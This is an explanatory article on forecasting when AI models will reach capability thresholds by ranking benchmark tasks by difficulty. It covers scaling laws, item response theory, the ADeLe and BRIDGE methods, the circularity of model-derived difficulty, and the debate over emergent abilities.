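# Ordering Benchmark Tasks by Difficulty to Test Predictions of AI Capability Thresholds

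## Scaling laws, task difficulty and the basic prediction

Researchers can forecast what AI models will be able to do by ordering benchmark tasks by difficulty. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Researchers arrange the tasks from easy to hard, record which ones existing models solve, fit a curve to the results and extend it. The extended curve gives the amount of computing power, or the date, at which a future model should succeed on tasks that present models mostly fail.

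The method draws on two older bodies of work. Research on scaling laws provides formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, and educational testing provides statistical methods for placing test-takers and questions on a common scale. The forecasts matter most for abilities that could do harm, because a developer who expects a training run to produce such an ability can prepare safeguards before the run ends.

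### Training compute and loss

A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, and its parameters are adjusted to improve the predictions. The loss is the average prediction error, where the error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Some authors instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and carries the same information.

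Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for estimating it. Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to two models. One has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The other has 13.2 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

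The main finding of Kaplan and colleagues was that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, along a power law. Later authors usually write the law with a floor:

L = A·C^(-k) + L0

Here A and k are positive fitted constants, and L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Subtracting L0 and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line: log(L - L0) = log A - k·log C. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without L0 and found a small exponent, k ≈ 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. They saw no bend at the upper end of their data, but noted that the line must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Slopes also differ between training setups, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as "a local empirical model" and not as a theorem.

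A scaling law in compute alone assumes that compute is divided well between model size and training text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, start from a common formula, L = L0 + a/N^α + b/D^β, where N is model size and D is the amount of text. Increasing either one reduces the loss, but compute is proportional to N times D, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model leaves less for text. At the best split, the excess loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent k = αβ/(α + β). The law therefore describes training that is close to the best possible. Lourie and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the number of training settings they tried, such as different learning rates. In models of 4 to 34 million parameters, trying 4 or 16 settings per size gave no usable law, 64 gave a rough one, and only 256 gave an accurate one.

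Carefully controlled extrapolation can predict the loss of models trained with far more compute. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, but it also states that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

### Why loss does not settle which tasks a model can do

Loss is an average over a large body of text, and most of the tokens in it have little to do with any particular task. Two models can have the same loss even if one predicts program code better and the other predicts news better. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), models with equal training compute but different training data scored differently on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025)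 reports that as models grew, their loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, fell while their accuracy hardly changed. The proportional change in loss was about 48 times the change in accuracy. On arithmetic, accuracy rose as loss fell.

There is evidence for a tighter link. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs of different sizes and training strategies all fell on a single curve relating loss to performance on downstream tasks. But accuracy was averaged over five benchmarks, and averages are more predictable than their parts. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), from the research institute Epoch AI, likewise found overall scores fairly predictable from scale and individual tasks much less so. Drawing on earlier experiments, Lourie and colleagues state that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as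 long as their pretraining data are the same, which reconciles much of this evidence. Even then, somebody has to measure those capabilities, and Lourie and colleagues report that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

Later stages of training also weaken the link. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for AI developers. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agreed that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objected that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards good outputs. The Rupture Brief (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, gives an example from Kaplan's data: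 GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

The effect also appears across a wider set of models. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed pretraining loss, their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

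A forecaster therefore needs a second fitted relation, from loss to success on tasks. Bhagia and colleagues built one by predicting a model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark, then converting that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. When they tried to predict accuracy directly from model and data size, the average error exceeded 30 percentage points. However, their curve must be fitted separately for each benchmark, and it does not distinguish between questions within a benchmark.

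### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, works question by question. It gives each test-taker a number for ability, θ, and each question a number for difficulty, z. The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic or Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

p = 1/(1 + exp(-(θ - z)))

where p is the chance of success. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 - p), by e, or about 2.7. Only the difference between θ and z enters the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

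Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, valued the model because it lets an analyst estimate the difficulties of questions without knowing anybody's ability, a property that carries over to AI. If two questions have difficulties -1 and 1, then among test-takers who solved exactly one of them, the odds that it was the easier one are e^(1-(-1)) = e^2, or about 7 to 1. These odds are the same at every ability level because ability, θ, cancels out.

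To turn this into a forecast, ability has to depend on compute. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, estimated abilities for 6,612 saved versions of small language models on ten benchmarks and found that ability rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family of models has ability 0 at 10^22 FLOP and gains 1.5 for every tenfold increase in compute:

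θ = 1.5 × (log10 C - 22)

Three tasks have difficulty -1, 1 and 3. The Rasch formula then gives these chances of success:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Ability | Difficulty -1 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 10^23 | 1.5 | 92% | 62% | 18% |
| 10^24 | 3 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 10^24.9 | 4.4 | over 99% | 97% | 80% |

If 10^22 FLOP is the most compute used to train a model in this family so far, only the first row is an observation and the rest are predictions. A model reaches 50% on the hardest task when its ability equals 3, at 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundred times the present compute. Reaching 80% requires odds of 4 to 1, so ability must exceed difficulty by ln 4, or about 1.39. That takes about 10^24.9 FLOP, roughly eight times the compute needed for 50%. Based on their compute, this invented line would put the two real models of Bhagia and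 colleagues at about 23% and 35% on the hardest task.

In the Rasch model every task's curve has the same steepness. The two-parameter model adds discrimination, d, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the task's difficulty:

p = 1/(1 + exp(-d(θ - z)))

With d = 1 this is the Rasch model. Changing d leaves the 50% point of the hardest task at 10^24 FLOP but shifts the 80% point. The family reaches 80% at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP with d = 2 and at about 7 × 10^25 with d = 0.5, some 24 times as much. A forecast of reliable success therefore depends on d, which the difficulty ranking does not provide.

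Unequal discrimination can also change the order of difficulty. The curves of two tasks can cross, as *The 2PL model (2PLM)* illustrates, so which task is harder depends on the test-taker's ability. If the middle task in the example has d = 2 and the hardest has d = 0.5, the model at 10^22 FLOP has a 12% chance on the middle task and an 18% chance on the hardest. At 10^23 FLOP the chances are 73% and 32%, in the expected order.

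### Predictions in compute and predictions in time

The calculation above uses a scaling law, which relates model results to compute, so its output is an amount of compute. Many published forecasts instead use a release-date trend, a curve fitted to model results over time. Epoch AI has projected its capability index forward this way. It has also combined the trend with data on training compute to separate the effect of more compute from that of better software, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

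The difference becomes clear when the example includes growth over time. Suppose that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. The family then goes from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP in about 3.3 years. Now suppose that better methods also make each FLOP three times as effective every year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the family reaches 50% success on the hardest task after about 1.9 years, with a model that used only 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The original scaling law would have predicted a success rate of about 20% for that model.

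A release-date trend includes the effect of such improvements without measuring them separately. This works as long as they continue at the same pace, but they have not always done so. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the most recent two years of its data as in the two years before. The acceleration began in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning.

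### Three meanings of "capability threshold"

A predicted capability threshold can mean any of three things. One is a jump in a score, as in emergence, where a benchmark score stays near chance over a range of model sizes and then rises sharply. The example has no such jump, since every probability in the table rises smoothly.

A threshold can also be defined as a chosen success rate at a chosen difficulty, such as 50% on tasks of difficulty 3. This kind of threshold exists wherever the curve passes through the chosen rate, and nothing special need happen to the model there. Raising the rate from 50% to 80% moves the threshold by almost a factor of ten in compute.

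A threshold can also be a line in a safety policy that obliges a developer to act once it is crossed. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Such a line need not be near 50% success. At 10^22 FLOP, the model in the example has a 5% chance of success on the hardest task, but about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. If the task were dangerous, developers might reasonably set the policy line there, well before a forecaster using the 50% rate would report that a threshold had been crossed.

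### The premises of every prediction

All forecasts of this type rest on four premises, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The order of difficulty holds for AI models, including models stronger than those in the data. Crossing curves break this premise, and so can an order that comes from human opinion. It is open to testing. Rasch sorted children by how many mistakes they made in reading aloud and checked whether the relative difficulty of the texts changed from group to group. It did not, and a researcher can sort AI models in the same way.

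2. One number per task and one per model are enough. A model may be strong in programming and weak in chemistry, and Rasch already allowed that a person's parameter might need more than one dimension. Truong and colleagues found strong correlations between the abilities they estimated on most of their ten benchmarks, which supports a single number. Their models came from one controlled experiment that varied size and training text, though, so they had fewer ways to differ than models from rival companies.

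3. Steps on the scale are comparable. In the example the move from difficulty 1 to 3 costs as much compute as the move from -1 to 1, because the formula makes equal differences equal in log-odds. An ordering alone does not guarantee this, and analysts often choose a scale that straightens the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks on which a model should succeed half the time, because progress then looks roughly linear.

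4. The fitted relation continues beyond the data. The example extends a line across two to three orders of magnitude of compute that nobody has yet spent. The line that Truong and colleagues found comes from models of at most a billion parameters, and they fitted its slope and starting point separately for each mix of training data. Their method also needs difficulties estimated from the answers of earlier models. A task that every model so far has failed cannot supply one: the failures are consistent with a difficulty just out of reach and equally with one far beyond it.

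## How tasks are placed in order of difficulty

Forecasting from easy tasks to hard ones requires a difficulty estimate for every task. Experts can rate the tasks, or people can attempt them. A designer can raise a setting such as puzzle size, an annotator can score what each task demands, or a statistical model can infer difficulty from AI models' results. These methods differ in cost, and some measure how hard tasks are for people, whereas the forecast depends on how hard they are for AI.

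### Expert ratings and human success rates

Using the difficulty ratings supplied by a benchmark's designers takes the least work. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples. Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, has levels from very easy to hard. MLE-bench, which draws on 75 machine-learning competitions, has levels from low to hard. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, annotators placed each repair in one of four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours.

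Such ratings require little more than having an expert read the task, but they are coarse. They don't rank tasks within a level, and a "hard" task in Cybench isn't necessarily as difficult as a "hard" task in MLE-bench. Raters also imagine how a person would do the task, and a model may do it differently.

Researchers can measure difficulty, rather than judge it, by giving the tasks to people and counting how many succeed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) mentions a dataset by Tang and colleagues that has five difficulty levels based on human scores. Harder tasks require many more participants. If one person in 1,000 can solve a task, a researcher must test about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The result also depends on who takes part. Nearly everyone in a sample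 of the public would fail a problem in algebraic geometry, compared with perhaps half of a sample of specialists.

When everyone tested can finish a task, its difficulty can instead be measured by how long they take. The research organisation METR times human experts as they work, and Cybench records how long the first team to solve each challenge took in the original competition. Cybench's times range from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours.

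### Puzzle ladders

Some tasks have a setting that can be raised in steps to make them harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n - 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. A designer can create as many difficulty levels as needed with almost no effort, including levels far beyond what present models can manage, and nobody has to rate them.

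It is usually clear which tasks are harder, but often unclear why. Suppose a model solving the Tower of Hanoi gets each move right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is 97% with 5 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. The chance falls only because more disks require more moves, since the model is equally good at choosing each move. Zhou and colleagues call this effect amalgamation. In their simpler example, getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but requires no better arithmetic. Failure on a harder task may therefore reflect the model's error rate per step and be only weak evidence about its reasoning.

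Tools can remove differences in difficulty between tasks. A short program solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, so adding disks does not make the puzzle meaningfully harder for a model that can write and run code.

Difficulty levels in different series of tasks also have no common unit. Zhou and colleagues considered calibrating their reasoning scales by adding steps to generated problems, but decided against it because each type of problem would have had its own scale.

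### Rubrics: the ADeLe scales

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") replaces the single difficulty number with a profile of the demands a question makes. Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high, with no upper limit).

| Group | Demand scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
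| Knowledge | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere); volume (how long a competent person needs) |

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess fails. It is 75% for a question with four options.

Each rubric describes its levels in words and gives three sample questions per level. Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same thing on every scale, so they tied each level to the share of people who can answer its questions. Roughly one person in 10^(l-1) should be able to answer a question of level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. On the knowledge scales, the five levels correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. The team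 based the rule on education statistics and extended it to the other scales as a rule of thumb. ADeLe's levels are therefore a structured form of expert judgement about how hard questions are for people.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, use the rubrics to score 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 scores. Human annotators took 30 to 60 minutes to score 50 questions on one scale, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to do the same work.

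To check the results, five team members scored a sample of 900 items, with three people scoring each item, and settled large disagreements in a meeting. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, and the annotators' agreement with one another before the meeting averaged 0.83. The annotators attributed their own errors to causes including misread terms, gaps in knowledge and tiredness. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-V3 and obtained an average agreement of 0.83.

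**How a model's curve is built.** Item response theory gives each task a curve. ADeLe instead gives each model one, which shows how the chance of success falls as demand rises. Most questions make several demands at once, so the analyst first has to isolate one scale:

1. For each level of the chosen scale, keep only the questions that have that level on the chosen scale and no higher level on any other. One medical question, for example, has level 2 for identifying relevant information but level 5 for applied science. It drops out of the first scale's curve, because a model that fails it probably lacks the medicine.
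2. Calculate the model's success rate on the remaining questions at each level from 1 to 5.
3. Fit an S-shaped logistic curve through these points. Levels count equally, except that those with fewer than 100 questions count for less. An extra point fixes success at zero at an imaginary level 20 and carries half of the total weight.
4. Read off the model's ability, which is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

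In practice the team calculates ability as the area under the curve from level 0 up. For a logistic curve with midpoint θ and steepness d, that area is ln(1 + e^(dθ))/d, which is almost exactly θ when the curve starts near 100%. The area has the advantage of never being negative, even for a very weak model.

For knowledge of natural sciences, the first step leaves 3,785 questions for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 62% of them correctly and has an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 more copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5 would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but would leave its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, unchanged. An ordinary benchmark score, like accuracy here, changes with the mix of easy and hard questions.

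The procedure has weaknesses. The questions kept after the first step depend on which demands happen to occur together in the chosen benchmarks. Some of the strongest models also have abilities above 5, beyond the highest annotated level, and those values depend partly on the assumed failure at level 20.

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, to use a question's 19 numbers to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model answered correctly gets a higher predicted probability than one it answered wrongly. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. In the hardest test, they withheld entire benchmarks from the training data.

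| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ADeLe numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One difficulty rating from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The predicted probabilities were close to the real success rates, with an average gap of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

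The last row bears on whether one number per task is enough. For that comparison, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o how difficult each question was. The full profile is clearly better on familiar tasks, but its lead shrinks from 0.11 to 0.05 on new benchmarks. A single order of difficulty therefore loses information, though less on new benchmarks, where forecasters most need help. The three numbers unrelated to any particular skill also do surprisingly well on familiar tasks, which suggests that much of what makes benchmark questions hard is length, unfamiliarity and the lack of options to guess from.

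Zhou and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. It puts ability minus demand into the Rasch formula for each scale, then averages the probabilities, giving extra weight to the lowest. A model with one ability far below what a question demands will usually fail, however strong its other abilities are. The method reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the full set of questions.

All of these tests concern new questions for models that had already been tested. They do not predict how a future model will perform, which would require a second relation, between ability and compute or time. The scale also needs harder questions, because OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, already answered 84% of the set correctly and has long since been overtaken.

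### Estimates from the models' own results: BRIDGE

The remaining method infers difficulty from which models solve each task, without raters or rubrics. It treats a task as easy if most models solve it and hard if only the strongest do. The simplest version counts successes, but a raw count is misleading when some tasks have been tried mainly by weak models and others mainly by strong ones. Item response theory corrects for this by estimating model ability and task difficulty together.

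Liu and colleagues did so with the two-parameter model. They used records of success and failure on METR's 170 tasks and on four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, Cybench and GDPval, a collection of office and professional work. About half of the possible model-task pairs had a result. The cost comes from running the models, and many of the runs came from public leaderboards.

The difficulties that come out have no natural unit, so BRIDGE converts them to human working time. METR's tasks have known human times, h, and Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line between the logarithm of these times and the estimated difficulty, b:

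log h = slope × b + intercept

The line explains 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). Each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26, so a one-hour task is about five units harder than a one-minute task. For a task that nobody has timed, the analyst estimates its difficulty, b, from the models' results and reads the human time off the line.

Cybench's first-solve times were not used to fit the line, so they can be used to test BRIDGE's estimates. The estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded time for 92.3% of the tasks, but R² fell to 0.45. They are therefore usually about the right length but much less reliable for ranking challenges. Other methods did worse. Estimates based on raw success rates were far too short. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, asked to estimate times from the task descriptions, put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the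 times.

The Cybench result is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model had solved, and those are the tasks whose solution a forecaster would want to predict. Second, the common scale depends on the few models with results on more than one benchmark. In their list, only GPT-4o has results on both METR's tasks and Cybench, and only six models have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified.

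MLE-bench shows that difficulty depends on the scoring rule as much as on the task. Liu and colleagues treated each competition as three tasks: making a valid entry, beating the median entry and winning a medal. They put valid entries at anything from under a minute to several hours of human work, and most medals at 4 to 64 hours.

### The circularity problem

Using task difficulties estimated from model results to predict model progress is partly circular. If "hard" means "solved only by the best models so far", then better models solve harder tasks by definition, so a chart of steady progress up the scale partly repeats the information used to build it.

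Chance makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 160 tasks are all equally difficult and that four models each have a 50% chance on every one. By luck alone, all four models will fail the same ten or so tasks and solve another ten or so. An analyst who ranks the tasks by these results will find a "hardest" group with a success rate of zero. A fifth model that is no better than the others will solve about five of those ten tasks. On a chart this looks like a jump from 0% to 50% on the hardest tasks, although ability has not changed.

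The analyst can detect this error by ranking the tasks with one set of models, fixing the order, and then testing it on models that were not used in the ranking. If the order reflects real differences in difficulty, a new model's success rate falls steadily from the easiest tasks to the hardest. In the example, the fifth model would also solve about half of the ten "easiest" tasks, which shows that the order carries no information about difficulty.

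The choice of held-out models depends on the claim being tested. Holding out a random selection is enough to show that an order is stable across existing models. Testing a forecast requires a back-test, which sets the order using only older or smaller models and tests it on newer or larger ones. Otherwise the order contains information that no forecaster would have had.

BRIDGE does not include a test of this kind. When Liu and colleagues deleted results at random, the difficulties hardly changed, with a correlation above 0.97 after half the data was removed. But random deletion leaves some results from every generation of models. They also found that the length of solvable tasks doubles about every six months, but this comes from a single fit that includes the newest models and takes its time scale from METR's human data. The result agrees with METR's own trend but is not an independent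 forecast. Results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues rank Claude 4.5 Opus above Gemini 3 Pro, whereas a similar analysis by Epoch AI ranks Gemini 3 Pro first.

Human times and rubrics can order tasks without depending on any model's success. On METR's tasks, difficulty estimated from model results closely fits human time, which is good evidence that an order based on models reflects more than chance. ADeLe goes further and calculates each model's ability from that model's results alone. However, Zhou and colleagues included only benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level scored below 75%, so model results still influenced the choice of questions.

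Even a sound back-test cannot give a reliable difficulty for a task that all the older models failed. An outside measure could supply an estimate. For example, a forecaster could use BRIDGE's line to convert the human time for an unsolved task into a provisional difficulty, assuming that people and models find the same things hard.

### When people and AI disagree about what is hard

Two benchmarks are a hard test of this assumption. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people could solve when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the top level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, with problems meant to be hard even for experts. Any order based on human success would rank ARC-AGI-3 as far easier than Tier 4.

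That order did not hold for AI models. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that frontier models scored under 1% when the benchmark was released. The best model had scored about 5% on Tier 4 eight months earlier, in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised Tier 4 in September 2026, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

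Models took longer to score well on ARC-AGI-3 under its standard test setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). By this measure, models had nearly solved the benchmark that is hard for experts but still had trouble with the one that people can solve.

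With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, however, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Changing the test conditions was enough to remove the remaining difficulty, so a difficulty estimated under one setup may not hold under another. Model scores also rose quickly, from below 1% in March to above 70% within eight months. Neither the March score nor the tasks' difficulty for humans would have helped predict this rise.

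The two benchmarks use different scoring rules, so small differences between their scores mean little. But the mismatch between human and AI difficulty is too large for scoring alone to explain, and it fits other evidence. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the rankings of 52 small models across many benchmarks. Rankings on PIQA and SIQA, two tests of common-sense reasoning that supposedly measure the same human ability, were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.058. People are also poor at guessing where models will fail. Zhou and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which human predictions of GPT-4's answers were marginally better than chance.

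Human-made difficulty orders are much more reliable within one kind of work than across different kinds. METR's tasks mostly involve software and computing, where the time humans take closely tracks how difficult the tasks are for models. A forecaster can reasonably use human times to rank two programming tasks, but has far less reason to trust them for comparing a programming task with an unfamiliar puzzle. ADeLe's separate scales should in principle handle such comparisons better, but so far they cover only text questions, not interactive environments such as those in ARC-AGI-3.

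## Why benchmark scores can jump while models improve steadily

Ordering tasks by difficulty helps a forecaster only if models show some sign of progress on the hard tasks before they start to solve them. On some benchmarks they appeared to show none, with successive models scoring no better than chance until a larger one did well. Researchers disagree about whether the models really improved that suddenly or whether the scoring method hid steady progress.

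### The evidence for emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". It concludes that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Their evidence came from published results for models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each prompt contained at most a few solved examples, followed by a new question for the model to answer.

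| Task | At or near chance | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | Smaller GPT-3 and LaMDA models | GPT-3 at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, LaMDA at 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models up to about 10^22 FLOP | The same families at 3 to 5 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Smaller Gopher models | Gopher at 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
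| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | GPT-3 and Chinchilla up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP | PaLM at 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last case shows that flat scores can mislead. GPT-3's developers suggested that its failure on Word in Context might come from its architecture or training objective, but PaLM later succeeded with more compute and no major change of architecture.

However, the compute threshold for an ability can differ between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason. They also sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand and found no clear pattern in which types were emergent.

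### How a scoring rule creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these models had improved steadily and that the scoring rule made this improvement look like a jump. For example, a task might have a ten-token answer and give credit only if all ten tokens are correct. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

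| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Full-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% increases the full-answer score by only 11 points, while raising it from 80% to 95% increases the score by another 49.

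A small test makes the jump look sharper. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time gives a fully correct ten-token answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. Large gaps in size between the tested models have a similar effect. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, so a smooth but steep climb in performance between them would look like a jump.

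They tested the explanation by giving these models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems and scoring the same outputs in two ways. Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped under exact match but improved smoothly under token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

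Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the emergent results that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench. Over 92% of them used either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those rules, since very common rules would account for most jumps regardless. Rescoring the same model on the same task is better evidence because only the scoring rule changes. On tasks where LaMDA's score jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

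Researchers also created jumps on purpose by changing how they scored models. In small networks that compress and reconstruct images, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score rose sharply. Image classifiers that improved smoothly on single handwritten characters seemed to jump when they had to label several in a row correctly.

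Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities are products of measurement, but they did not rule out that language models can have real ones. They added that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some would show a jump by chance.

Even where the explanation holds, full-answer accuracy is hard to forecast. Near 95%, each point of error in the per-token forecast shifts the full-answer forecast by about 6 points. If a forecaster expects 95% and the model reaches 93%, it gets 48% of full answers right instead of 60%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. In the extreme case, a model could get every token wrong in a tenth of its answers and make no mistakes in the rest. Its per-token and full-answer accuracy would then both be 90%, whereas the table gives a full-answer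 accuracy of 35%.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

The ten-token calculation does not apply to a multiple-choice test, where the model only has to pick an option. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that scores on these tests are hard to predict because they depend partly on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options.

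On a multiple-choice question, a model gives each option a probability out of everything it could write next. The scorer keeps only the probabilities of the listed options, rescales them to add up to one, and marks the answer correct if the correct option has the highest probability. The result therefore depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. Suppose the correct option has 40% after rescaling on a question with four options. The model is right if the other three have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 60%.

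A larger model can even get a question wrong that a smaller one got right, despite giving the correct option a higher probability. Suppose the smaller model gives the correct option a probability of 1% and a tempting wrong option 0.5%, while the larger model gives them 3% and 4%. Only the smaller model answers correctly. The probabilities of correct and incorrect options typically rose together as compute increased, presumably because larger models are better at recognising what kind of phrase should come next.

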